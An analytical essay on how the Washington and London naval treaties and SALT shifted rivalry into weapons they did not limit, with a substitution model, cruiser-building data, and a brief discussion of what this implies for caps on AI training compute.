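# Arms treaties that moved competition into weapons they did not limit, and what this implies for caps on AI compute

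## When a treaty limit moves competition instead of reducing it

Arms control treaties usually limit only some of the weapons their parties could build, such as battleships or missile silos, so a government that accepts a limit can put the money and engineers it saves into something else. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned of this in July 1969, while the Nixon administration prepared for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. He told an interagency meeting that if you leave weapons systems open, you "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool yourself that you have accomplished something. The standard examples are the cruisers that navies built after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the warheads that the two superpowers added to their missiles after SALT I in 1972. The same worry applies to proposals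 to cap the computing power used to train artificial intelligence, since developers could turn to better algorithms, heavier use of existing models, or work that nobody counts.

Smith was answering Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who had asked why anyone would choose the most comprehensive agreement over a more limited one. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record the answer in reported speech, so the wording may not be exactly his. Kissinger later restated the dispute for the President. Supporters of a broad agreement thought that a narrow one would shift the race into the permitted areas, and opponents stressed how hard a broad one would be to verify.

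*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) dates the remark to June 1969 in the text but to a National Security Council meeting on 17 July in a footnote. July is correct, but the meeting was of the Review Group, a committee that prepared business for the Council. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from mid-June do not contain the phrase.

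### Gaps, limits and cheating

A gap is a category or property of a weapon or technology that a treaty leaves unlimited. A limit is binding when it is lower than what a state would otherwise have built, so a ceiling of twenty ships does not bind a navy that wanted fifteen. Growth in a gap is redirection if the limit caused it, and continuation if it would have happened without the limit. The two look the same from the outside, because in both cases states build more of what the treaty does not cover after it comes into force.

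An exchange at the first Hague Conference in 1899 illustrates these terms. Russia, which had the largest army in Europe, proposed that no state should increase its military budget for five years. Huntington (1958) recounts in *Arms Races* that the Germans replied that Russia already had all the soldiers it needed, and that a freeze would not stop it from building strategic railways to its western border, which would menace Germany more than extra troops. On the German reading, the railways were a gap and the freeze did not bind Russia. If Russia had signed and then built the railways, this would have been continuation, because the freeze would have taken away nothing Russia wanted.

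A state that builds weapons a treaty does not limit is still complying with the treaty, so this is different from cheating. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) makes this distinction for the naval treaties between the world wars: all the signatories looked for advantage within the limits, and Germany and Japan also broke them. Better inspection catches cheating, but closing a gap requires new terms. Gaps also make cheating harder to detect, which was Smith's other reason for wanting a broad agreement in 1969. If a treaty bans all additional missiles, any new missile suggests a violation, but if it bans only some types, observers first have to work out which type they are looking at.

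Gaps also depend on what a treaty measures. Huntington distinguishes quantitative increases in military power, where a state adds to its existing forces, from qualitative ones, where it replaces them with new and more effective forms. A treaty that limits only one of these leaves the other open. A navy that may have no more ships can still give each one better guns, and a state barred from a new type of missile can still build more of its older weapons. Kissinger (1974) raised the problem with numerical limits when he set out options for the next SALT agreement. He wrote that equal numerical limits that left both sides free to improve their weapons could produce a "massive technological arms race in unrestrained characteristics".

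An AI treaty would most likely limit the number of computing operations. Developers train a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, by having computers process a great deal of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to respond to a request is called inference. Both training and inference consist of enormous numbers of additions and multiplications, each of which is one FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. (A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 116 days.) A compute cap bans training runs above a set number of operations, or bans holding more than a set amount of hardware. A cap on training runs leaves at least two gaps. Developers can improve algorithmic efficiency, so that a method needs less compute to reach a given level of performance,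 and they can scale inference, which means getting better results by using more compute when the trained model runs. A cap on hardware would restrict inference too, but not algorithms.

### A model with two weapons

How much a gap matters depends on how well the free weapon can stand in for the limited one. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution: how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. They use a standard formula for it, usually to describe how a firm combines labour and machines, and the formula works just as well for a state that draws its military power P from two weapons in amounts x and y:

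P = (0.5x^r + 0.5y^r)^(1/r)

The number r expresses how well the weapons substitute for each other, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). Suppose that the state has a budget of 100 and that a unit of either weapon costs 1. Without a treaty it buys 50 of each and has P = 50. (If r = 1 any other split would serve it equally well.)

Now suppose a treaty caps x at 20. The state had wanted 50, so it spends the 30 units of money this frees on the other weapon, which raises y to 80. If the two weapons are perfect substitutes (r = 1), power is the average of 20 and 80, which is 50, so the treaty has not reduced it. As r tends to 0, the formula becomes the square root of xy, and P is 40. At r = −1, P is 32. If the weapons are perfect complements, only the scarcer one counts, and P is 20.

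In all these cases the state redirects 30 units of spending, but the amount of power it has lost differs. So even good evidence that effort moved into a gap in the treaty is not enough to show whether the treaty failed.

Suppose next that the state wants to get back to P = 50. When r tends to 0, it needs y = 125, because y has to rise by the same factor of 2.5 by which x fell. Total spending then goes up from 100 to 145. When r = −1, the state cannot get back to 50, because P never passes 40 however large y becomes. With a cap this tight, recovery is impossible once r is below about −0.76.

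| r | Elasticity of substitution | P when x = 20 and y = 80 | y needed for P = 50 | Total spending for P = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 45 | 93.5 | 113.5 |
| tends to 0 | 1 | 40 | 125 | 145 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 32 | out of reach (P stays below 40) | – |
| tends to −∞ (perfect complements) | 0 | 20 | out of reach (P stays at 20) | – |

A cap on x makes y a worse buy, unless the two are perfect substitutes. In the case where r tends to 0, with 50 of each weapon, another unit of y adds about 0.5 to P. With x at 20 and y still at 50, it adds about 0.32, and by the time y reaches 80 it adds only 0.25. The state in the model still buys more of y, either because its military budget is fixed and the money can't be spent on anything else, or because it insists on its old level of power. If the treasury took the 30 units back and spent them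 on schools, P would drop to about 32 and none of the spending would move to y.

Whether a state insists on its old level depends on what it wants the weapons for. Huntington distinguishes absolute goals, where a state seeks the level it believes it needs whatever others have, from relative goals, where it seeks a ratio to a rival. A state with an absolute goal of 50 will go to 145. Two equal rivals with purely relative goals can accept the same cap, stay at 40 each, and be no worse off against each other. But if one raises y to gain a lead, the other has reason to follow, and both head toward 145 again even though neither has an absolute goal.

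The model is crude because it holds r and the price of y constant. A binding limit gives designers a strong incentive to make y cheaper and a better substitute for x, so a substitute that looks poor when the treaty is signed may look much better ten years later.

### Earlier statements of the idea

Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, made Smith's point in nearly the same words eleven years earlier, in 1958. He wrote that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone, but take certain areas out of the competition and "direct that competition into other channels". He argued that limits on the number of weapons tend to push rivals to improve quality, while limits on innovation tend to push them to build more. For example, a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might set off a race in aircraft production and bases.

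Huntington welcomed what Smith saw as self-deception, at least when the limit was on numbers. He thought races in quantity were more dangerous than races in quality because they shift an ever larger share of national resources from civilian to military use, and governments have to stir up hostility towards the enemy to justify the sacrifice. They also tend to leave one side clearly ahead. A race in quality is more like a series of short races, each with a new start, so no lead lasts. The Soviet Union, for example, exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. Huntington also thought that a race in quality does not normally cost more. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships of the line.

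This is a serious argument, but it shows at most that rivals in a technological race stay level, and both may still be in greater danger. According to the U.S. State Department minutes of the Council meeting in June 1969, Smith asked whether the two superpowers would be better off in ten years with MIRVs (missile payloads of several warheads, each aimed at its own target). He answered that both would be worse off, given how much the missiles could carry. If he was right, a limit that pushed effort towards such weapons would do harm even if neither side gained a lead.

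The classical theory of arms control comes from two 1961 books, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*. Maurer describes this school's aim as a stable balance of terror. Agreements should restrict weapons that threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, such as large and accurate missiles, and leave unrestricted those that make retaliation certain, such as missiles on submarines. On that view, a shift of effort from one weapon to another may be exactly what negotiators want, depending on which weapon it moves to. Critics in Maurer's survey doubt that weapons divide so neatly into stabilizing and destabilizing ones. If the critics are right, negotiators cannot steer competition with much confidence, and Smith's warning still largely applies.

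Bull came back to the subject in 1971, when people were looking for precedents for SALT. He wrote that the 1922 treaty "channelled competition" into the ships it did not limit, in a passage that Gray (1974) quotes in *The Urge to Compete*. Gray thought the evidence so far suggested that SALT I had encouraged the technological race, though he conceded that the data were still missing.

Huntington, Smith and Bull all use the image of a channel. The image depends on the assumption that the amount of rivalry is fixed, so blocking it in one area moves it to another. The model represents this as a fixed budget of 100. The assumption is sometimes roughly true of defence ministries, but it has to be shown for each treaty, because a government can also let its total spending fall, or raise it for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

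### Telling redirection from continuation

Wohlstetter (1974) complained that people used theories of the arms race as blunt instruments in debates about weapons. He asked negotiators to start from the actual record of the competition, not a "hypothetical and legendary" one. That advice is especially relevant to gaps in treaty limits.

States often shift effort between weapons without a treaty. Germany turned to building a navy when its race with France in land forces slackened in the 1890s, and went back to its army when the naval race with Britain slackened in 1912. France was too far behind Britain in sailing ships of the line to catch up, so it put its effort into steam, and by 1858 each country had 29 steam ships of the line. If a treaty had limited sailing ships in the 1850s, historians might well have concluded that it caused France to build the steam fleet.

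The other reason is that states choose what to limit. Huntington observed that they agree most easily on weapons that matter less to the balance between them. He thought the Washington negotiations succeeded partly because of a feeling, especially in the United States, that the battleship was past its peak, and that Britain and Germany could settle their naval ratio in 1935 because air power had replaced sea power as the decisive factor between them. If he is right, treaties will often limit weapons that are already losing importance, while newer weapons would be growing even without a treaty. A simple before-and-after comparison would then make redirection look more common than it is.

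Three tests help separate the possibilities. The first is whether the growth began before the limit. If a navy had already ordered the ships, or engineers were already testing the device, signing the treaty cannot have started the build-up, but it may have sped it up. The pace of growth therefore matters as well as the starting date. If growth stays at the same rate through the signing, it looks like continuation. A sharp rise just afterwards may be due to the treaty. However, a state that expects a cap on one weapon may start on another during the talks, and this is redirection even though it comes before the signature. Dates alone will not reveal that, but budget requests and internal papers may.

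The second test is whether the limit was binding and freed effort for weapons the treaty did not limit. A ceiling above a state's own plans frees nothing. A binding ceiling does, and advocates of arms control count this as a benefit. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* notes that resources not spent on certain weapons can promote security in other ways. But the treasury may keep the money, or the people and plant may be unsuited to the other work. A shipyard can switch from large warships to smaller ones fairly easily, but a crew that digs missile silos cannot design a guidance system. A treaty can also increase effort on unlimited weapons without freeing any resources. Gray cites "assurances" from the Senate hearings on SALT I, one of which was to maximize strategic capabilities within the constraints of the agreements. Where officials make such promises to win support for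 a treaty, and would not have made them otherwise, the treaty has caused the extra effort even if it saved no money.

The third test is whether total capability ended lower than it would have been without the treaty. Capability can grow under a treaty and still be lower than it would have been, but this is hard to establish without knowing what each state had planned to build. A treaty can pass this test even if states redirect their spending to weapons it does not limit. In the model, with r tending to 0 and a fixed budget, the state moves every freed unit of its budget into those weapons and its power still falls from 50 to 40. To keep its power at 50, the state would have to spend 45 per cent more on weapons than before.

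## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the building of cruisers

Bull's remark that the 1922 treaty channelled competition into other ships is mainly about cruisers, the fast, lightly armoured warships that navies used for scouting and attacking or protecting merchant shipping. The conference that produced the treaty was called to deal with capital ships. In 1921 the United States was talking of a fleet larger than Britain's, and Japan planned eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships totalling 1,878,043 tons and build no more for ten years. The Associated Press (1921) reported that this went further than the keenest advocates of disarmament had dared to hope.

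### The terms

The five naval powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect in August 1923. Its text, printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, names the capital ships each country could keep and sets ceilings for the fleets that would eventually replace them.

| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling for capital ships | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
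|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns over 16 inches in calibre. The United States could finish two ships already under construction, Britain could build two new ones, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927. Otherwise nobody could lay down a capital ship until November 1931. Carriers could normally displace up to 27,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. Tonnage meant "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

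Every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The treaty set no limit on how many of these ships a country could build, or on their total tonnage.

Hughes had wanted ratios for the smaller ships too. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the report of New Zealand's delegate, explains how that part of the plan failed. Britain proposed to abolish submarines, and when the others refused, it would not accept any limit on the cruisers, destroyers and other craft that hunted them. Its delegates pointed out that during the war Britain had needed at least three thousand vessels to deal with German submarines, though usually only nine or ten were operating near its coasts. Britain also claimed about 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Naval Gazing, 2018),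 an article on a naval history site.

### Where the cruiser limit came from

Naval Gazing traces the treaty's cruiser limits to the British Hawkins class, large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns that Britain had begun during the war. *Washington Standard Tonnage*, in the British parliamentary record Hansard, lists four of them at 9,770 to 9,996 tons after later modifications. The 10,000-ton limit therefore let Britain keep building cruisers as big as its biggest. The Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* shows the naval committee discussing that limit only in the last days of December 1921, about seven weeks into the talks.

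The maximum became the standard design because of how the treaty defined a capital ship. Any new warship, other than a carrier, counted as one if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun larger than 8 inches. A cruiser a few hundred tons too heavy would therefore have been a capital ship, and hardly any navy could lay one down before 1931. Navies also had little reason to build smaller cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their total cruiser tonnage. Under such a limit, two ships of 5,000 tons would have used the same allowance as one of 10,000. Without it, building a smaller ship saved only money, and that ship might then meet a rival's that was as large as the treaty permitted.

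The preference for 8-inch guns had a technical basis, though officers disagreed about how strong it was. *AHC/WI*, an online forum thread and a weak source, reposts a passage from a naval history in which a British officer, Dreyer, argues for the larger gun. A 6-inch gun could reach 20,000 yards, but at that distance gunners could reliably see only the splashes of larger shells, so they could not correct the smaller gun's aim. The American admiral Hilary Jones later valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one, because it was just as effective at normal battle ranges and fired faster. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that Jones made this estimate while helping to find a compromise with Britain.

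The table below counts treaty cruisers by the year they were laid down, using the dates that naval reference works usually give. The British column includes Australia's two ships.

| Year | British Empire | United States | Japan | France | Italy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1923 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1924 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1925 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
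| 1926 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1927 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1928 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 1929 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1930 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 44 |

The British and American columns of the table agree with the figures that William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, gave the House of Commons in November 1928. The British Empire then had seven 10,000-ton cruisers finished and six under construction, and the United States had none finished and eight under construction (Hansard, 1928). The table leaves out six smaller ships with guns of about 8 inches. Japan laid down two in 1922 and two in 1924, and Britain laid down one in 1927 and one in 1928.

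### Aircraft carriers as a second outlet

The treaty also let each country build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons and, "in order to effect economy," convert them from capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and Kaga. Britain began converting Courageous and Glorious in 1924 (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022).

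The treaty redirected the Lexington from a battlecruiser to a carrier, but it also capped total carrier tonnage. Two carriers of 33,000 tons each used up almost half of the American allowance, which was about a quarter of the ceiling for capital ships. The Americans could not fit a good carrier into 33,000 tons, so they stretched a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. Naval Gazing notes that both ships displaced 36,000 tons but were officially listed at 33,000.

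Britain, the United States and Japan together already had six carriers in service or under construction when the conference opened, and the treaty classed them as experimental so that their owners could replace them early. The US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton think the treaty still did much to encourage carriers, because navies had almost filled their allowances for battleships and hardly touched those for carriers. Carriers were poor substitutes for battleships in 1922 but often the better weapon twenty years later, while the treaty's ratios stayed the same.

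### Coolidge's message of February 1927

On 10 February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to negotiate limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In his *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* (1927), he called the Washington treaty an outstanding success and said that all its signatories had kept their obligations. He wanted a further agreement because, he wrote, the treaty had "stifled" rivalry in capital ships and carriers, and that rivalry was bound to surface eventually in the classes the treaty left free.

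Immediately after that sentence, Coolidge said he did not believe competitive building of cruisers had begun, so he was not claiming that the treaty had already shifted the race into them. He worried that certain powers had started large programmes, and that people in the United States and abroad were calling for more ships because other countries were building them. He saw in this the "germ of renewed naval competition". He was predicting that competition would move into cruisers as navies imitated one another. He did not claim that money saved on battleships was paying for cruisers.

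Hansard (1927) lists 11 cruisers under construction that same month for the British Empire, 6 for Japan and 2 for the United States. People disagreed about whether this amounted to competition. Coolidge had reasons to deny it, because he was asking rivals to negotiate and had backed a bill for ten more American cruisers seven weeks earlier. In the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926* (1926), he told reporters that the United States should build for its own needs, more or less regardless of what others did. He declined to comment when a reporter then asked about a claim by Thomas Butler, chairman of the House naval committee, that America's treaty partners had fooled it by building against the spirit of the agreement.

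When the negotiations opened that summer, Time magazine argued that limiting the size of cruisers but not their number had produced a new type, the "super-cruiser". That could be true even if Coolidge was right that navies were not yet racing.

### The Geneva conference of 1927

France and Italy stayed away from the conference Coolidge had called. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva on 20 June. They had all accepted the 5:5:3 ratio for battleships, and the Americans proposed extending it to cruisers, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Britain wanted 70 to 75 cruisers. Jones calculated that these would total about 600,000 tons, twice what the American navy had in mind.

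Both demands followed from geography. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and bases all over the world, so it needed many cruisers, which could be small. It proposed to reduce the size and guns of future cruisers, divide them into two classes and strictly limit the class with 8-inch guns. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted large cruisers that could steam a long way. The General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the US Navy, opposed separate classes because they might force the country to build small ships it had little use for.

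Britain's merchant fleet made the American navy even less willing to give up the 8-inch gun. Braisted notes that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion to cruisers as the United States. The Washington treaty allowed countries to strengthen the decks of such ships in peacetime to carry 6-inch guns. If all cruisers carried 6-inch guns too, converted liners would be more serious opponents, and Britain's advantage at sea would grow.

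Parity made the disagreement hard to settle. Britain believed it needed a high limit to guard its trade, but to match Britain at that level the United States would have to build far more cruisers than it wanted. The Americans raised their offer to 400,000 tons, according to Braisted, while Time reported that the two sides could agree on 450,000, so total tonnage was not the whole problem. Jones thought that the Americans would use their allowance to build twenty-five 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, the type Britain most wanted to restrict. The conference ended on 4 August without an agreement.

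In 1925 the US Navy's General Board rejected any limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, arguing that limits would add to Britain's advantage in bases and merchant ships. The Washington conference had based its ceiling for individual cruisers on an existing British design. The navy came to treat that ceiling as its minimum requirement, and Britain could not negotiate it down.

### The American programme of 1929

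After Geneva, Congress and the General Board moved to enlarge the American programme. A bill before the Senate in late 1928, which became law in February 1929, provided for five new 10,000-ton cruisers in each of 1929, 1930 and 1931. With the eight that Congress had authorized in 1924, this made 23 cruisers with 8-inch guns. Ten lighter cruisers would bring the fleet to just over 300,000 tons.

Braisted points out that this was roughly what the United States had proposed as its own limit at Geneva. The programme was therefore large but limited, and it fits the relative goal that Huntington describes, because American officers wanted to match Britain and had a figure for what that would take. Coolidge gave a different reason while a new programme was being prepared. In the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 2, 1927* (1927), he says that many American cruisers were old and would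 soon need replacing. Builders had laid down only three of the fifteen new ships by the end of 1930, the year another treaty limited cruiser numbers.

### Did the treaty cause the cruisers?

The first test is whether the growth began before the limit, and the number of cruisers must be considered separately from their design. Britain's claim to 70 cruisers dates from Admiral John Jellicoe's tour of the empire in 1919–20, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, so the treaty did not create it. Hansard (1925) counts 19 Japanese cruisers laid down between the Armistice of November 1918 and April 1925, compared with 10 American and 5 British. Of the Japanese ships, 13 were small, with guns of 6.1 inches or less, and Japan had begun most of these before it signed the treaty.

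Much of the building in the 1920s also replaced old ships. Britain had 112 cruisers in 1914 and 51 in November 1928, including the seven new ones. In March 1924 the Admiralty calculated how many cruisers less than 15 years old each country would have in 1929, counting each year of war service as two. Hansard (1924) gives the results:

| | Already built | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 28 | 0 |
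| United States | 10 | 8 |
| Japan | 19 | 6 |
| France | 4 | 6 |
| Italy | 1 | 3 |

The thirteen treaty cruisers that Britain then laid down would raise its figure to 41, still far short of 70, so it is hard to see them as an outlet for surplus effort. The Admiralty had an interest in making its fleet look old because it wanted money for new ships, but the fall from 112 to 51 does not depend on how the Admiralty counted war service.

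The need to replace old cruisers cannot explain why Britain built such large ones, though. Britain wanted many small cruisers, and said so at Geneva. Yet Hansard (1930) records that it had not laid down a single cruiser with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918. All the cruisers it began in the decade had 8-inch guns, and all but two were of the full 10,000 tons. Britain needed numbers but was building the largest and most expensive cruiser the treaty allowed, because its rivals were doing the same. Hansard's *Great Powers Naval Strength* shows that Japan was already working on a 10,000-ton type by March 1924, six months before Britain laid down its first.

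Cruisers might have grown without a treaty, since the Hawkins class was already close to the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and Japan was putting 8-inch guns on ships of about 7,100 tons. Some might have grown past the limit. But five navies with such different needs probably would not all have settled on the same type of ship within about two years. The treaty probably led navies to build their smaller designs up to the limit, while keeping the largest from exceeding it.

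The second test, whether a binding limit freed effort for cruisers, has a different result for each country. The limit on capital ships did bind the United States. Salmond reports that it gave up fifteen unfinished ships on which it had already spent $332 million, a count that seems to include the two it was later allowed to complete. Most of the savings apparently stayed out of the navy. If they had gone into cruisers, the United States should have led the way, but it laid down its first treaty cruiser in October 1926, more than four years after signing. Hansard (1925) shows that by March 1925 Congress had voted money for only two of the eight ships it had authorized. In December 1926, Coolidge expected money for more cruisers to become available once the two converted carriers, on which he thought the country had spent about $45 million, were finished.

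Britain had less to give up because, as Naval Gazing argues in a reply to a reader, it lacked the crews and money to keep all its old battleships in commission anyway. The article itself says that the pause in building did terrible damage to Britain's private battleship yards, so part of the capacity that the treaty released was lost instead of moving to cruisers.

France and Italy are the best evidence that the treaty did not simply shift building from battleships to cruisers. They scrapped nothing in 1922, and the treaty allowed both to lay down capital ships from 1927. Neither did so during the ten-year pause, but together they began twelve treaty cruisers, more than a quarter of the total. They were short of money and chose to build cruisers rather than the capital ships they were allowed.

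Japan provides the strongest evidence that the treaty redirected competition into cruisers. It had calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but the treaty held it to 60 per cent in battleships and set no ratio for cruisers. By the end of 1927 Japan had laid down six treaty cruisers and four smaller ships with similar guns, while the United States had laid down two treaty cruisers. But Japan had already been building cruisers steadily before it signed, so some of these ships would probably have been built without the treaty, and only Japanese budget papers could show how many.

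On the third test, total capability, the treaty does well. The capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to give up totaled more than 1.6 million tons by Salmond's figures. The 32 treaty cruisers they laid down by 1930 came to about 320,000 tons, roughly a fifth as much. This comparison overstates the treaty's effect, since many of the scrapped ships were old and would soon have been retired. A stricter comparison leaves out old ships. The General Board had wanted an American battle fleet of 1,000,000 tons, and the treaty allowed 525,000, a reduction of 475,000 tons. All 23 of the planned treaty cruisers would have come to less than half of that reduction. However, the 1,000,000 tons was an admirals' request, and Congress might never have paid for it.

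The costs support the same conclusion, as far as one can compare them. Hansard (1927) puts the price of the 22 vessels, including seven cruisers, that Britain had ordered or laid down since December 1924 at about £20 million. That was about $97 million at the exchange rate of the time, less than a third of what the United States had already spent on capital ships it never finished.

Comparing tonnage and spending also overstates how far the cruisers could replace battleships. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one, and treaty cruisers had only thin armour to stop it. The General Board ranked these cruisers second only to capital ships, but they could not take a battleship's place in a fleet action. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) concludes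 that the naval treaties failed to halt the rivalry. That is right about the quarrels over cruisers, but through the 1920s the rivals were competing with smaller and cheaper ships than those they had agreed not to build.

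## The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the ships built around its limits

Three years after the Geneva conference failed, the United States, Britain and Japan met again in London and agreed to limit their cruisers, which the Washington treaty had left free. The treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, also capped their destroyers and submarines. It therefore limited most of the types of ship in which navies had competed in the 1920s, and the ships they built next show how far such an extension of limits curbs competition.

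### What the treaty limited

The negotiators resolved the Geneva deadlock by dividing cruisers into two classes according to their guns, so that Britain could have more of the lighter kind and the United States more of the heavier. According to Ramold's *London Naval Treaty* (2022), Japan also wanted many heavily armed cruisers to make up for having fewer battleships.

*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the full text on NavWeaps, gives the tonnage each navy could have by 31 December 1936. The totals and percentages below follow from those figures.

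| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60 |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70 |

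The treaty allowed Japan 12 cruisers with 8-inch guns, exactly the number it had already built or begun, counting its four smaller ones, so it could add no more. Britain's limit of 15 also matched the ships it had built or begun. The United States had planned 23 but was limited to 18, and it promised to delay the last three so that Japan would still have at least 68 per cent of the American tonnage in this class at the end of 1936. The American allowance for all cruisers, 323,500 tons, was slightly more than the 1929 programme would have produced, so the binding limit on the United States was the division between large and small guns.

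The treaty exempted some small ships. Navies could build as many surface warships of up to 600 tons as they liked, with any armament. Ships of 600 to 2,000 tons were also exempt if they had no torpedoes, no gun over 6.1 inches, at most four guns over 3 inches, and a designed speed of no more than 20 knots. The treaty did close one gap left by the Washington treaty, which had counted only aircraft carriers of more than 10,000 tons. In 1929 Japan had begun building the Ryujo, a carrier designed to be smaller than that. The new definition covered carriers of every size.

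France and Italy did not accept the tonnage limits in Part III, which contained the table above. The treaty's text names both as parties, although Ramold writes that they chose not to sign it. They could ratify the other parts, which included a longer pause in building capital ships, a limit of 2,000 tons on most submarines, and rules on attacking merchant ships.

The three navies that accepted Part III wanted protection against those that had not. Under Article 21, if a party thought that an outsider's shipbuilding materially affected its security, it could tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed and then build it. The other two could then raise their own limits in the same class proportionally. French shipbuilding could therefore lead Britain to build more, which would entitle the United States and Japan to do the same.

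### Large cruisers with 6-inch guns

The treaty separated the two classes of cruiser by gun calibre alone. The only limit on the size of a cruiser with 6-inch guns was still the 10,000-ton limit set in 1922. A navy that had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns could therefore build a ship just as large and arm it with many 6-inch guns.

Japan laid down the first two ships of its Mogami class in late 1931 and reported them as 8,500 tons, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. The United States followed with the nine ships of the Brooklyn class, which displaced nearly 10,000 tons and also had fifteen guns. The American ships were only partly a response to the Japanese cruisers, although Naval History and Heritage Command's *Brooklyn III (CL-40)*, a US Navy ship history, describes them as one. According to History of War's *Brooklyn Class Cruisers*, American designers started work in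 the autumn of 1930 and by early 1931, months before Japan laid down the Mogami, preferred a ship of 9,600 tons with twelve 6-inch guns. The Japanese ships did affect the number of guns, which the navy set at fifteen after an attaché's report on the Mogami class in March 1933.

History of War adds that the US Navy preferred 8-inch guns but accepted the treaty because it believed it could build a good 10,000-ton cruiser without them. Hilary Jones's estimate that a 6-inch gun was worth 0.96 of an 8-inch one shows why this seemed possible. A rough calculation supports his estimate. If shell weight rises with the cube of the calibre, an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. Nine 8-inch guns, the usual number on an American treaty cruiser, would then fire about 1.4 times as much weight per salvo as fifteen 6-inch guns. The 6-inch ship makes up the difference if its guns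 fire 1.4 times as fast, though its shells still penetrate less armour. In the two-weapon model, r was close to 1, so limiting the larger gun reduced fighting power only a little.

Britain was building small cruisers in the hope that other countries would copy them, and in July 1932 it proposed a maximum of 7,000 tons for future cruisers. It also asked the United States to delay laying down any larger 6-inch cruisers while a general disarmament conference was meeting. The State Department replied that it could not agree to suspend any of the planned ships, according to *Naval Dispute* in Papers Past.

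In November 1933 Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons that Britain would have to follow Japan and the United States, though he acknowledged that both were fully entitled to build what they were building. The approved programme was for one cruiser of 7,250 tons with eight guns and three of 5,400 tons with six guns each. He replaced it with two cruisers of about 9,000 tons and one of about 5,200 (Hansard, 1933). Because the treaty limited total tonnage, it stayed at a little over 23,000, and Britain got three ships instead of four.

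The shift to cruisers with 6-inch guns after the 1930 treaty is a clearer case of redirection than anything in the 1920s. Britain had begun no such cruisers between 1918 and 1930, and American design work on them started in the season when the treaty came into force. The US Navy wanted 8-inch ships but built 6-inch ones because the treaty stopped it from building more 8-inch ships. But the treaty also capped the total tonnage of 6-inch cruisers. Britain had to give up one ship to build larger cruisers. The Americans already had ten older cruisers of about 7,000 tons, which left room for seven new ones of 10,000 tons. They ordered those seven, then two more to replace old ships.

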